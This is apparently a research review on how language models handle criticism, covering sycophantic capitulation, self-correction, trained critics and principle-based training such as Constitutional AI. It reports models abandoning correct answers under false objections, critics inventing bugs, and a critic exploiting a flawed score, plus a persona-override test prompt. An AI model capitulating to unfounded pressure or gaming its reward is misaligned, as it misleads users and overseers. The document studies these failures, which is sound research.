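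A user can also give a plausible argument for a wrong answer, which resembles a bad critique more closely than "Are you sure?" does. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions with justifications lowered the score of every model tested. The scores of some strong models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, fell most when the justifications were real mistakes by another model. A model's resistance to wrong suggestions was only weakly related to how well it reasoned without them.

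### Where capitulation comes from

If preference tuning causes capitulation, models should resist objections before that stage and give in after it. Yao and colleagues tested this on 13 versions of open models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions included base models and models from successive stages of post-training.

The researchers asked multiple-choice questions and measured each model's certainty as the gap between the log-probabilities of its answer and a rival answer. They then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained version changed more of its correct answers than its base model did, at every level of certainty. The released models changed more than half of their least certain answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most certain ones.

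When the user instead proposed another option, the post-trained models switched to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases. How certain a model was of its original answer often made little difference, and the post-trained OLMo-2 models gave up all of their most certain answers. Yao and colleagues regard this as compliance, because a model that was weighing the suggestion as evidence should switch more readily when it was unsure. Qwen2.5 Instruct behaved more sensibly, switching on nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones, so post-training doesn't always remove the influence of certainty.

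Preference tuning can't fully explain why models capitulate. Tülu 3, one of the model families with every training stage available, capitulated most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference tuning. In OLMo-2, capitulation increased at every stage. But the tests scored only the letter of the model's answer, so they don't show what happens when a model can reason about an objection before replying.

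### Resistance can be stubbornness

A model that never changes its mind would pass all these tests. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) examined whether models that resist users also resist good evidence. They gave multiple-choice questions to two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and to two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The prompt included a claim that contradicted the answer the model would otherwise give, and attributed it either to the user or to a more reliable source, such as a textbook, an expert or a tool's output. Half of the claims were correct.

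Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Sonnet 5, so it is much less sycophantic by the usual measure. But it adopted a trustworthy source's answer only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Even if Opus 5 rejected every false claim from these sources, it accepted at most 54 per cent of the true ones.

Shapira and colleagues judge whether changing an answer was reasonable by the evidence available at the time, so following a textbook that is wrong can be reasonable. By this standard, Sonnet 5 trusted credible sources appropriately but trusted users too much, and Opus 5 was too slow to accept either. Sonnet 5's two rates are also further apart than Opus 5's, which is some evidence that it better distinguished strong support from weak.

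The same trade-off appeared when the researchers tried to make a single model less sycophantic. Prompts that warned only about deferring to the user also made models less likely to accept claims from trustworthy sources. The two reductions were correlated at 0.87 across the frontier models. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues similarly found that the internal components involved in yielding to pressure overlap considerably with those involved in learning from evidence.

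Another test by Shapira and colleagues suggests that winning approval isn't the only reason models capitulate. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both conditions. Rewarding models for pleasing users may have helped create the habit, but apparently the habit no longer depends on the user seeing the answer.

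### What a teacher who is always right rewards

Suppose three students each attempt 100 problems and get 60 right at first. They then receive one comment on each answer and can change it. The first student always changes the answer, the second never does, and the third accepts 90 per cent of valid criticism and rejects 90 per cent of false objections. When a student changes a wrong answer in response to valid criticism, the new answer is right half the time. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong.

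| Student | Final score if the teacher criticises only wrong answers | Final score if someone challenges every answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always changes | 80 | 20 |
| Never changes | 60 | 60 |
| Weighs the comment | 78 | 72 |

When the teacher criticises only wrong answers, the obedient student corrects 20 of its 40 mistakes and keeps all its right answers. The student that weighs criticism corrects only 18, because it sometimes rejects valid comments. Rewarding the final answer therefore favours obedience with this teacher. When someone challenges every answer, the obedient student still corrects 20 mistakes but abandons all 60 of its right answers.

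Very little false criticism is enough to reverse the ranking. If someone wrongly objects to three of the 60 right answers, the obedient student's expected score falls to 77, while the student that weighs comments scores about 77.7.

Klissarov and colleagues' training resembles the first of these two conditions. The teacher comments only after the program has rejected an answer, so a comment always means that the answer was wrong. The student has no reason to consider whether the teacher is mistaken. It still has to understand the comment, because switching to another wrong answer earns no reward. The training could therefore make a model better at using criticism but less likely to question whether the criticism is justified.

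One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. The teacher told the trained model that a term should not appear in an equation. The model noted that the equation seemed correct according to its earlier analysis, then looked for a way the teacher could be right. It found a change of scale that made the term negligible and concluded that the teacher was right. This is good reasoning about how the comment could be true, but the model never seriously considered that it might be false. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy and leave the question for later work. A direct test would be to give the model false criticism of its correct answers before and after training.

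Commenting on right answers as well as wrong ones doesn't by itself teach a model to resist bad criticism. Song and colleagues' critiques came with a verdict, and if the verdict is always accurate, the best policy is still to obey it. Their teacher saw the problem and the student's solution but no reference answer, so it may sometimes have criticised a correct attempt by mistake. But any such mistakes weren't a planned part of the training.

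Critics can develop the same imbalance. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a critic rewarded for getting another model to fix wrong answers made more aggressive suggestions, which increased the risk of turning correct answers into wrong ones.

### Mixing good and bad criticism

The worked example suggests training a model on both valid and invalid criticism, so that it can't do well by always changing its answer or by never changing it. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) did this with arguments between models.

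Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discussed trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers generated several replies, prompting the model to hold firm in some and to be receptive in others. This produced a tree of possible conversations. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then paired replies to the same message and used preference tuning to make the higher-scoring one more likely. They balanced pairs in which the better reply resisted a wrong argument with pairs in which it accepted a right one.

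They also trained versions on only one kind of example. The table shows accuracy on new conversations, half challenging a correct answer and half correcting a wrong one.

| Training of Llama 3.1 70B | Keeps a correct answer (%) | Accepts a correction (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Only accepting | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Only resisting | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
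| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training only on resistance nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections and, on average, didn't improve its resistance. Results varied greatly between runs, and some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Balanced training improved both abilities in this model. With Mistral 7B, it raised the share of correct answers kept from 25.3 to 53.0 per cent but lowered the share of corrections accepted from 65.6 to 59.2 per cent.

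The gains also appeared in the "Are you sure?" test. The original 70-billion-parameter model scored 73.1 per cent before the challenge and 40.1 per cent after it. With balanced training, it scored 73.2 per cent before and 73.4 per cent after. Over several rounds of argument, it adopted misinformation in 23 per cent of cases on average, down from 61 per cent, even though these questions came from different sources than the training data.

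Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then studied what determined whether the trained 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer. They could predict its decision about 96 per cent of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to weigh the two answers against its existing knowledge. This limits the method, because a model that gives a high probability to a wrong answer will tend to reject correction.

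Later results are less encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained their four small models to resist unsupported pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. Resistance training on a set of fact-checking questions reduced the share of correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after seeing evidence by about 50 points. Training on both goals helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset the two abilities still didn't improve together. After this joint training, Qwen3-8B, which had initially yielded least, yielded more often on three of the four datasets.

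The difference between these studies may come partly from their training examples. In Ma and colleagues' study, invalid challenges only applied pressure, while valid ones came with a reference note. A model could therefore learn to react to the presence of a note without assessing its content. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' conversations, right and wrong answers both came with arguments, so the form of a message was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right. The studies also used different models and tests, so this explanation remains uncertain.

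Other training methods cover only part of the problem. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) trains models on cases where a user challenges a correct answer or the question contains a false statement. The model should resist the error in both cases, so a fair evaluation would also have to check that it still accepts valid corrections.

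In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a student model to produce a stronger model's improved answer after reading the problem, the student's own attempt and a critique of it. They mixed correct and incorrect attempts, got the best results when half were correct, and concluded that the student had learned to judge whether a critique was valid. But the critiques of correct attempts were supposed to describe their merits, so the student mainly saw wrong answers corrected and right answers confirmed, and it could do well by following both kinds of critique.

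They also trained students on critiques from other problems, while keeping the same correct answers as targets. A student trained this way scored 18.3 per cent on AMC23, a set of competition problems, although it could in principle have learned to ignore the irrelevant text. A student that saw the same generic sentence every time scored 26.7 per cent, and one with relevant critiques scored 31.7 per cent. Adding bad criticism to the training data can therefore do harm if the examples don't teach the student to recognise it.

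Kapusuzoglu and colleagues present case studies in which their student model ignored nonsensical critiques and solved the problem correctly, as evidence that it could reject bad ones. But nonsense is relatively easy to dismiss. A student is more likely to receive criticism with the kind of mistakes that misled DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which came from another model's genuine attempt to solve the same problem.

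## Can models write criticism worth learning from?

The critic in most of these experiments had an advantage over the student, such as access to the reference solution or many more parameters. A developer who wants an agent to solve new problems may have no such critic. The easiest substitute is the agent itself, but researchers have debated since 2023 whether a model's criticism of its own work is useful.

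### Two loops from 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model in three roles. The model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then writes a new version after reading all the earlier drafts and feedback. This continues for up to four rounds, without any change to the weights. Examples in the prompt encourage the model to identify a specific passage and suggest a concrete change. For example, when a draft program added the numbers from 1 to *N* in a loop, the model recommended the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

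Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and found an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. That average combines different measures. In dialogue, GPT-4 compared its own first and final replies and preferred the final one 74.6 per cent of the time and the first 25.4 per cent, which counts as a gain of 49 points. In mathematics, which has an answer key, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1. ChatGPT gave feedback that everything looked good for 94 per cent of the mathematics problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

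The content of the feedback mattered on some tasks. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback. But when it had to speed up a program, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 under the same three conditions.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for agents that can attempt a task several times. An evaluator decides whether each attempt succeeded. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent keeps its last few reflections and reads them before trying again.

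In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, agents often fail because they act for many steps as if they had an object they never picked up. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of trials, a gain of 22 points over the baseline. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the gain was 20 points.

### Gains that needed the answer key

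In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one in the first place. They repeated some of the early experiments in two versions. In one, as in several earlier studies, a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop once the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

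| Model and test | First answer | Up to two revisions, with answer key | Two revisions, without answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Stopping at the first right answer can produce a large gain by itself, as in Cupiał and colleagues' experiments. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would correct half of its mistakes in two more attempts. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent without any criticism, close to the 89.7 per cent in the table.

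Reflexion's results on HotPotQA had the same weakness, because the evaluator checked each answer against the key. The ALFWorld results are more convincing. A simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or had taken more than 30 actions. The baseline agent also restarted whenever the rule fired, but without a reflection, and it stopped improving after six or seven trials. So the reflections helped more than extra attempts alone, and the agent didn't need to know the solution.

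Huang and colleagues found a different problem in *Self-Refine*. One of its tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8 per cent of the words in its first draft, more than the 67.0 per cent *Self-Refine* had reported after revision. Revising that draft lowered the figure to 75.1 per cent.

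GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA without an answer key may come from a prompt that pushed it towards another option. GPT-4-Turbo, also without a key, finished between 0.5 and 3 points below its first answers when the researchers tried three feedback prompts. With only 200 questions, each of these gaps could be due to chance, but all six were losses, so reviewing its own reasoning mostly wasted computation for this stronger model.

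Three copies of ChatGPT that read and criticised one another's solutions did worse on GSM8K than a majority vote among independent answers. The copies reached 83.0 per cent after nine responses, while a vote among nine answers reached 88.2 per cent.

### When self-correction can work

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They applied a stricter standard for a fair test, in which the first answer must get as much effort and information as the revision. For example, a system that searches the web only when revising might have got its first answer right if it had searched earlier. By this standard, they found no major study in which prompting a model to criticise itself had worked on general tasks.

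Self-criticism can still work when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than recalling a correct list. Correction also works when reliable information comes from outside the model, such as the output of a program, and when developers fine-tune a model to give feedback, though many studies of this approach used more than 100,000 training examples.

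Kamoi and colleagues concluded in their survey that the main obstacle is writing good feedback, since models can revise well once they have it. Jiang and colleagues' later experiments suggest that this overestimates models' ability to revise, because their student models often failed to apply accurate critiques. The survey also covers research only up to May 2024. Newer models sometimes gain a good deal from self-feedback, as Qwen3.5-9B did in Cupiał and colleagues' tests, but others still do worse than with plain retries. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by better self-criticism. Tayal and colleagues point out that if an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, its own feedback can't identify what is missing.

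### Rewarding the second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train the skill directly. They first had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition problems from the MATH benchmark, told it that its solution might contain an error, and had it try again. The table shows the results before training and after several kinds of imitation training, as percentages of all problems.

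| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

After imitation training, the model either still changed right answers to wrong ones or left nearly every answer alone. Kumar and colleagues give two explanations. First, the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made, so it learned to correct errors that weren't its own. Second, the model could do well on the examples by writing its best first answer and then barely changing it.

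Ordinary reinforcement learning has the second problem too. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that answers correctly at once and repeats its answer gets the same reward as one that finds and fixes a mistake. The researchers' method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first stage rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so the model can improve only by learning to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them.

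Before this training, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first, and afterward it scored 4.4 points higher. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these two figures, so most of it comes from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. In one example, the model multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192, then gives the wrong remainder when dividing by 7. On its second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, which makes the arithmetic easier, and gets the right remainder.

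SCoRe needs no critic or larger model, but it does need an answer checker during training. The model writes a new solution without first writing a critique, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to revise, but not that it can explain what was wrong. In 2026, Song and colleagues and Klissarov and colleagues each went further by training models to predict critiques, which also taught the models to criticise their own work.

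### Why a closed system needs a good critic

SCoRe got its rewards from an answer key, and the later methods used a teacher. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) considers whether an agent could keep improving with no outside information. Schaul calls this "Socratic learning" when the agent's inputs and outputs are both language, though it doesn't have to involve questioning. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

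Schaul imagines an observer outside the system who measures how well the agent performs. Because the system is closed, this measurement can't reach the agent, which has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a critic or a reward function. The agent can then master any ability under three conditions:

- The feedback is informative enough to learn from and agrees with what the observer wants, and it continues to agree as the agent changes.
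- The agent's experience covers everything the observer cares about. A critic that would always prefer the better answer is no help if the agent never produces that answer.
- The agent has enough capacity and computing power.

Schaul expects computing power to keep growing, so he treats the first two conditions as the fundamental limits. Nothing inside a closed system can correct the feedback used to correct an agent's behaviour. In the *Self-Refine* experiment, for example, if ChatGPT accepts its faulty mathematics as correct, another round of the same review is unlikely to help. The gains on HotPotQA came from opening the system to an answer key, which gave the agent the observer's own verdict.

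One hypothetical example in the paper is an agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. The agent states smaller results and proves them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Over time it collects results it can reuse, until it proves the hypothesis itself. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the agent improves.

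For other subjects, Schaul proposes many "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything an agent might write. Another critic would choose the games and could drop any that had done more harm than good. This makes the critic's job easier, but its choice of games must still match what the observer wants.

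### Critics that help people find faults

Other researchers have trained models to write critiques for people to use. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more faults than people who didn't. The advantage was similar for summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

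The researchers also compared a model's ability to detect faults in an answer with its ability to describe them. They trained each model on both tasks together, so any knowledge it used to detect faults should also have been available when it wrote critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear sign that these critiques were catching up with the models' ability to detect faults. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their criticism.

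This gap matters because "yes, there is a fault" gives a person or a student model little help in fixing it. But the gap might not always mean that the model knows of a specific fault it hasn't described. A model could learn that clumsy summaries are usually wrong and correctly answer "yes" without finding the mistake.

Two years later, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a critic called CriticGPT to find errors in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases on code with naturally occurring model errors. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

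CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could mislead reviewers. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. These models are far less capable than today's, so their error rates are weak evidence about current critics. Invented bugs still matter for training, because no person filters them out when a student model revises its work automatically.

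### A specialist critic for agents

An agent needs advice before a mistake spoils the rest of the task. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to give it. In their method, Critique-Guided Improvement, the agent and the critic are both copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each step, the agent proposes five possible actions. The critic assesses whether each one contributes to the task, is allowed and is efficient, then grades it and suggests an improvement. The agent reads all five critiques and chooses its action.

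The researchers had GPT-4 write critiques while looking at an expert's route through the same task. They kept only critiques from attempts that fully succeeded, and trained the small critic to write similar ones without seeing the route. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three simulations: WebShop (online shopping), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and TextCraft (making items from recipes in Minecraft).

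| Source of advice | Original agent | Agent trained on expert examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| A model that scores each action | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| The agent's own critiques | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| The trained critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

Self-critique made both agents worse, while the trained critic helped both and did better than the much stronger GPT-4o. The trained critic, a small model, had learned from expert routes through the same simulations, so it could pass on knowledge about them that GPT-4o lacked. Its advantage therefore doesn't show that it was better at criticism in general. Once the agent had itself learned from expert examples, the trained critic's lead over feedback in the form of numerical scores shrank from 38 points to 6.

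Yang and colleagues think the lead was also smaller because training on expert examples made the agent less able to use advice. They therefore trained it on its own successful attempts, including the critiques it had read and the actions it then chose. After three rounds, it scored 74.2 with the critic's help, compared with 58.2 for an agent that learned from its successes without a critic. When they left the pairs of critiques and actions out of the first round, the score with the critic fell from 68.5 to 50.4, so the agent evidently had to learn how to use advice.

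The critic was still advising the agent during these tests, so the 74.2 doesn't show how much the agent had learned to do on its own. Some of the gain may also come from overlap between training and test tasks. The paper describes the ScienceWorld training tasks as a sample from that simulation's test set, and ScienceWorld is where the critic helped the original agent most.

### Convincing critiques and useful ones

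CriticGPT learned from people's preferences, and the critic in Critique-Guided Improvement learned by imitation. A third option is to reward the critic according to how well the student's revised work turns out. Suppose one critique of the earlier Django repair is that the type check is hard to read and should produce a clearer error message, and another is that an empty list never reaches the check. A hurried reviewer might find both convincing and prefer the first because it is better written, but only a revision based on the second can pass the test.

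Rewarding a critic for plausible critiques favours whatever persuades the reviewer, including invented bugs that sound real. If the reward instead depends on how much the revision improves, it tests whether the advice works, and an invented bug earns nothing unless the revision improves anyway.

The result of a revision is still an imperfect measure of a critique, because the student may fail to apply a correct critique or succeed by luck after a useless one. Suppose the student succeeds 60 per cent of the time after good advice and 30 per cent after useless advice. If each critique gets one revision, the good one wins 42 per cent of the time, the useless one wins 12 per cent, and the rest are ties. Over many problems, rewarding the critic for these results teaches it to give better advice, but slowly.

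A critic can also earn the reward by writing out the solution instead of helping the model work it out. *Critique-RL* reported that a critic rewarded only for fixing wrong answers may become too aggressive in criticizing right ones. The method also requires a way to score the revision, and there may be no reliable score for the hard-to-evaluate answers that Saunders and colleagues wanted to help people with.

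### When advice goes stale

Several research groups trained critics on revisions in 2025, but they generally didn't keep training them alongside the agent. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *No More Stale Feedback* that a fixed critic becomes less useful as the agent improves. Early in training, an agent may not know how to operate the simulation, so general advice helps. Later, it makes subtler mistakes, and the same advice is redundant or misleading.

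Their method, ECHO, trains the two models together:

1. The agent attempts a task and receives a score between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate critiques.
3. The agent makes eight new attempts, each with one of the critiques in its prompt.
4. GRPO trains the agent on the scores of the new attempts, and trains the critic on how much each critique improved the score.

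The critic's reward is ln((1.1 − *s*) / (1.1 − *r*)), where *s* is the score of the first attempt and *r* is the score of the new one. The same improvement earns a larger reward when the first score is higher: going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. Because GRPO compares only critiques of the same attempt, the first score cancels out, and the critic learns which of its eight critiques led to the best result. The logarithm still increases the advantage of a critique that leads to a near-perfect score. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the difference in advantage between the last two is roughly twice what it would be if the reward were the plain difference in scores. Using that plain difference lowered the final result on WebShop from 90.0 to 86.7.

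The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B after training. DeepSearch tests whether an agent can answer questions by searching for evidence.

| Simulation | GRPO without a critic | With a fixed critic | With a critic that trains alongside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

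The agent with the fixed critic did worse than an agent with no critic on two of the four simulations. With a larger student model, Qwen2.5-7B, this happened only on ScienceWorld. Training the critic added 11 to 25 per cent to total training time.

The researchers also tested retries without a critique. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, these scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than the first attempt, while retries with a critique scored 2.8 to 7.5 points higher. The critiques became more specific during training, as the theory predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the WebShop critiques and found that the share giving only general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent, while the share identifying a precise error rose from 13 to 42 per cent. The critic's prompt allowed at most two brief suggestions about general strategy, which made it harder for the critic to write out a solution.

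The comparison with a fixed critic is weaker evidence than it looks that a critic's advice becomes less useful as the agent improves. The fixed critic was apparently an ordinary copy of the starting model, never trained to write useful critiques for these tasks, so some of its disadvantage must come from that rather than from the agent's progress. The WebShop training curves are better evidence, because the fixed critic did well at first and fell behind later. A cleaner test would be to train a critic alongside the agent, freeze it halfway, and check whether its advice then loses value.

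Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same score trains both the critic and the agent. If the score has a flaw, the critic can learn to exploit it, and will earn a reward each time it teaches the agent to do the same.

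## Can critique against written principles teach conduct?

Mathematical answers can be checked against a key and code can be run against tests, but conduct has no comparable check. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi network, a model could withhold the help by refusing curtly, lecturing the user or briefly explaining the risks, and people disagree about which is best. Developers therefore write down principles and have a model judge responses against them. A model trained this way might learn to act on the principles, or only to produce the sentences that usually accompany them.

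### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to fix a fault in an earlier assistant from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The people who rated its answers had rewarded evasion, so it often met sensitive questions with a stock refusal. The new method replaced human judgments of harm with a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain language. It works as follows:

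1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that is meant to elicit something harmful. When the prompt asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (an invented name).
2. The model reads an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
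3. The model rewrites the answer. It now advises against the hacking, for the reasons in the critique.
4. The model repeats the critique and revision, for four rounds in all, each under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
5. The researchers fine-tune a base model on the prompts and revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.
6. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model reads both and picks the better one under a principle, such as what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.
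7. The researchers train a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The critique exists as text only in the first four steps. The fine-tuning leaves it out, as in imitation learning from language feedback.

Step 6 reduces the judgment to a number and discards the reason for it. Suppose the judging model gives a probability of 0.48 to a polite explanation and 0.12 to a curt refusal. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2. A standard preference model then learns to score the explanation higher than the refusal by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

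Bai and colleagues also had the judging model reason step by step before choosing. After reasoning, the model usually gave one option a probability close to 1, and training on such confident labels produced more extreme responses. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. With this limit, even a very good argument for an answer could raise its score only about 0.4 above the other answer's.

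Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than models trained on human feedback, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favoured it because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older assistant had learned from ratings that rewarded evasion.

When Bai and colleagues skipped the written critiques and asked for a revision directly, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough for a capable model.

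There were also early signs of recitation. After too much reinforcement learning, the model added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

### Training a model to reason about the policy

Constitutional AI never shows the constitution to the trained model, which has to infer it from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text itself. It starts with a reasoning model (one that writes out a chain of thought before it answers) that has had no safety training. The developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor responses. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the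 model to produce the reasoning and answers that passed the filter.

This resembles the self-distillation in Song and colleagues' experiments, but uses a policy instead of a critique. The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward model's judgment is again a number.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an untraceable payment method so the police can't find him, and hides the request in a simple letter-substitution code. The o1 model decodes the message, identifies the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses. On public benchmarks, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones. But o1 also reasoned at length before answering, which GPT-4o did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policy.

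Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that a model can learn to reason about safety without reliably behaving safely. They fine-tuned six small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The small models picked up the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers after reasoning about safety. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer at first got a safe one more than half the time.

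The student's internal state was also closer to the original model's when its answers were unsafe. Picking whichever of the eight answers was least like the original cut the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks, but somewhat reduced general ability. Some of the original model's behaviour had evidently survived the new training. OpenAI's model learned from its own reasoning instead of another model's, so it may have less of this problem.

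### A model that describes its own character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) added a stage of self-reflection in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 constitutions for personas that ranged from loving to sarcastic to deliberately malicious. Each constitution was a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

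First, a larger model answers prompts with the constitution provided, the student answers without it, and preference tuning makes the student favour the larger model's answers. The student then writes its own training text. It produces 10,000 reflections, including Wikipedia-style biographies of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Nobody criticises an answer at this stage. The student is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

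The tests measured whether the models could be made to drop the persona. In one, the user told the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the answer. Personas that existed only in a system prompt often disappeared, while the trained ones held up better on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual neutral voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in that second reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

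| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference tuning only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With self-reflection and self-conversation | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

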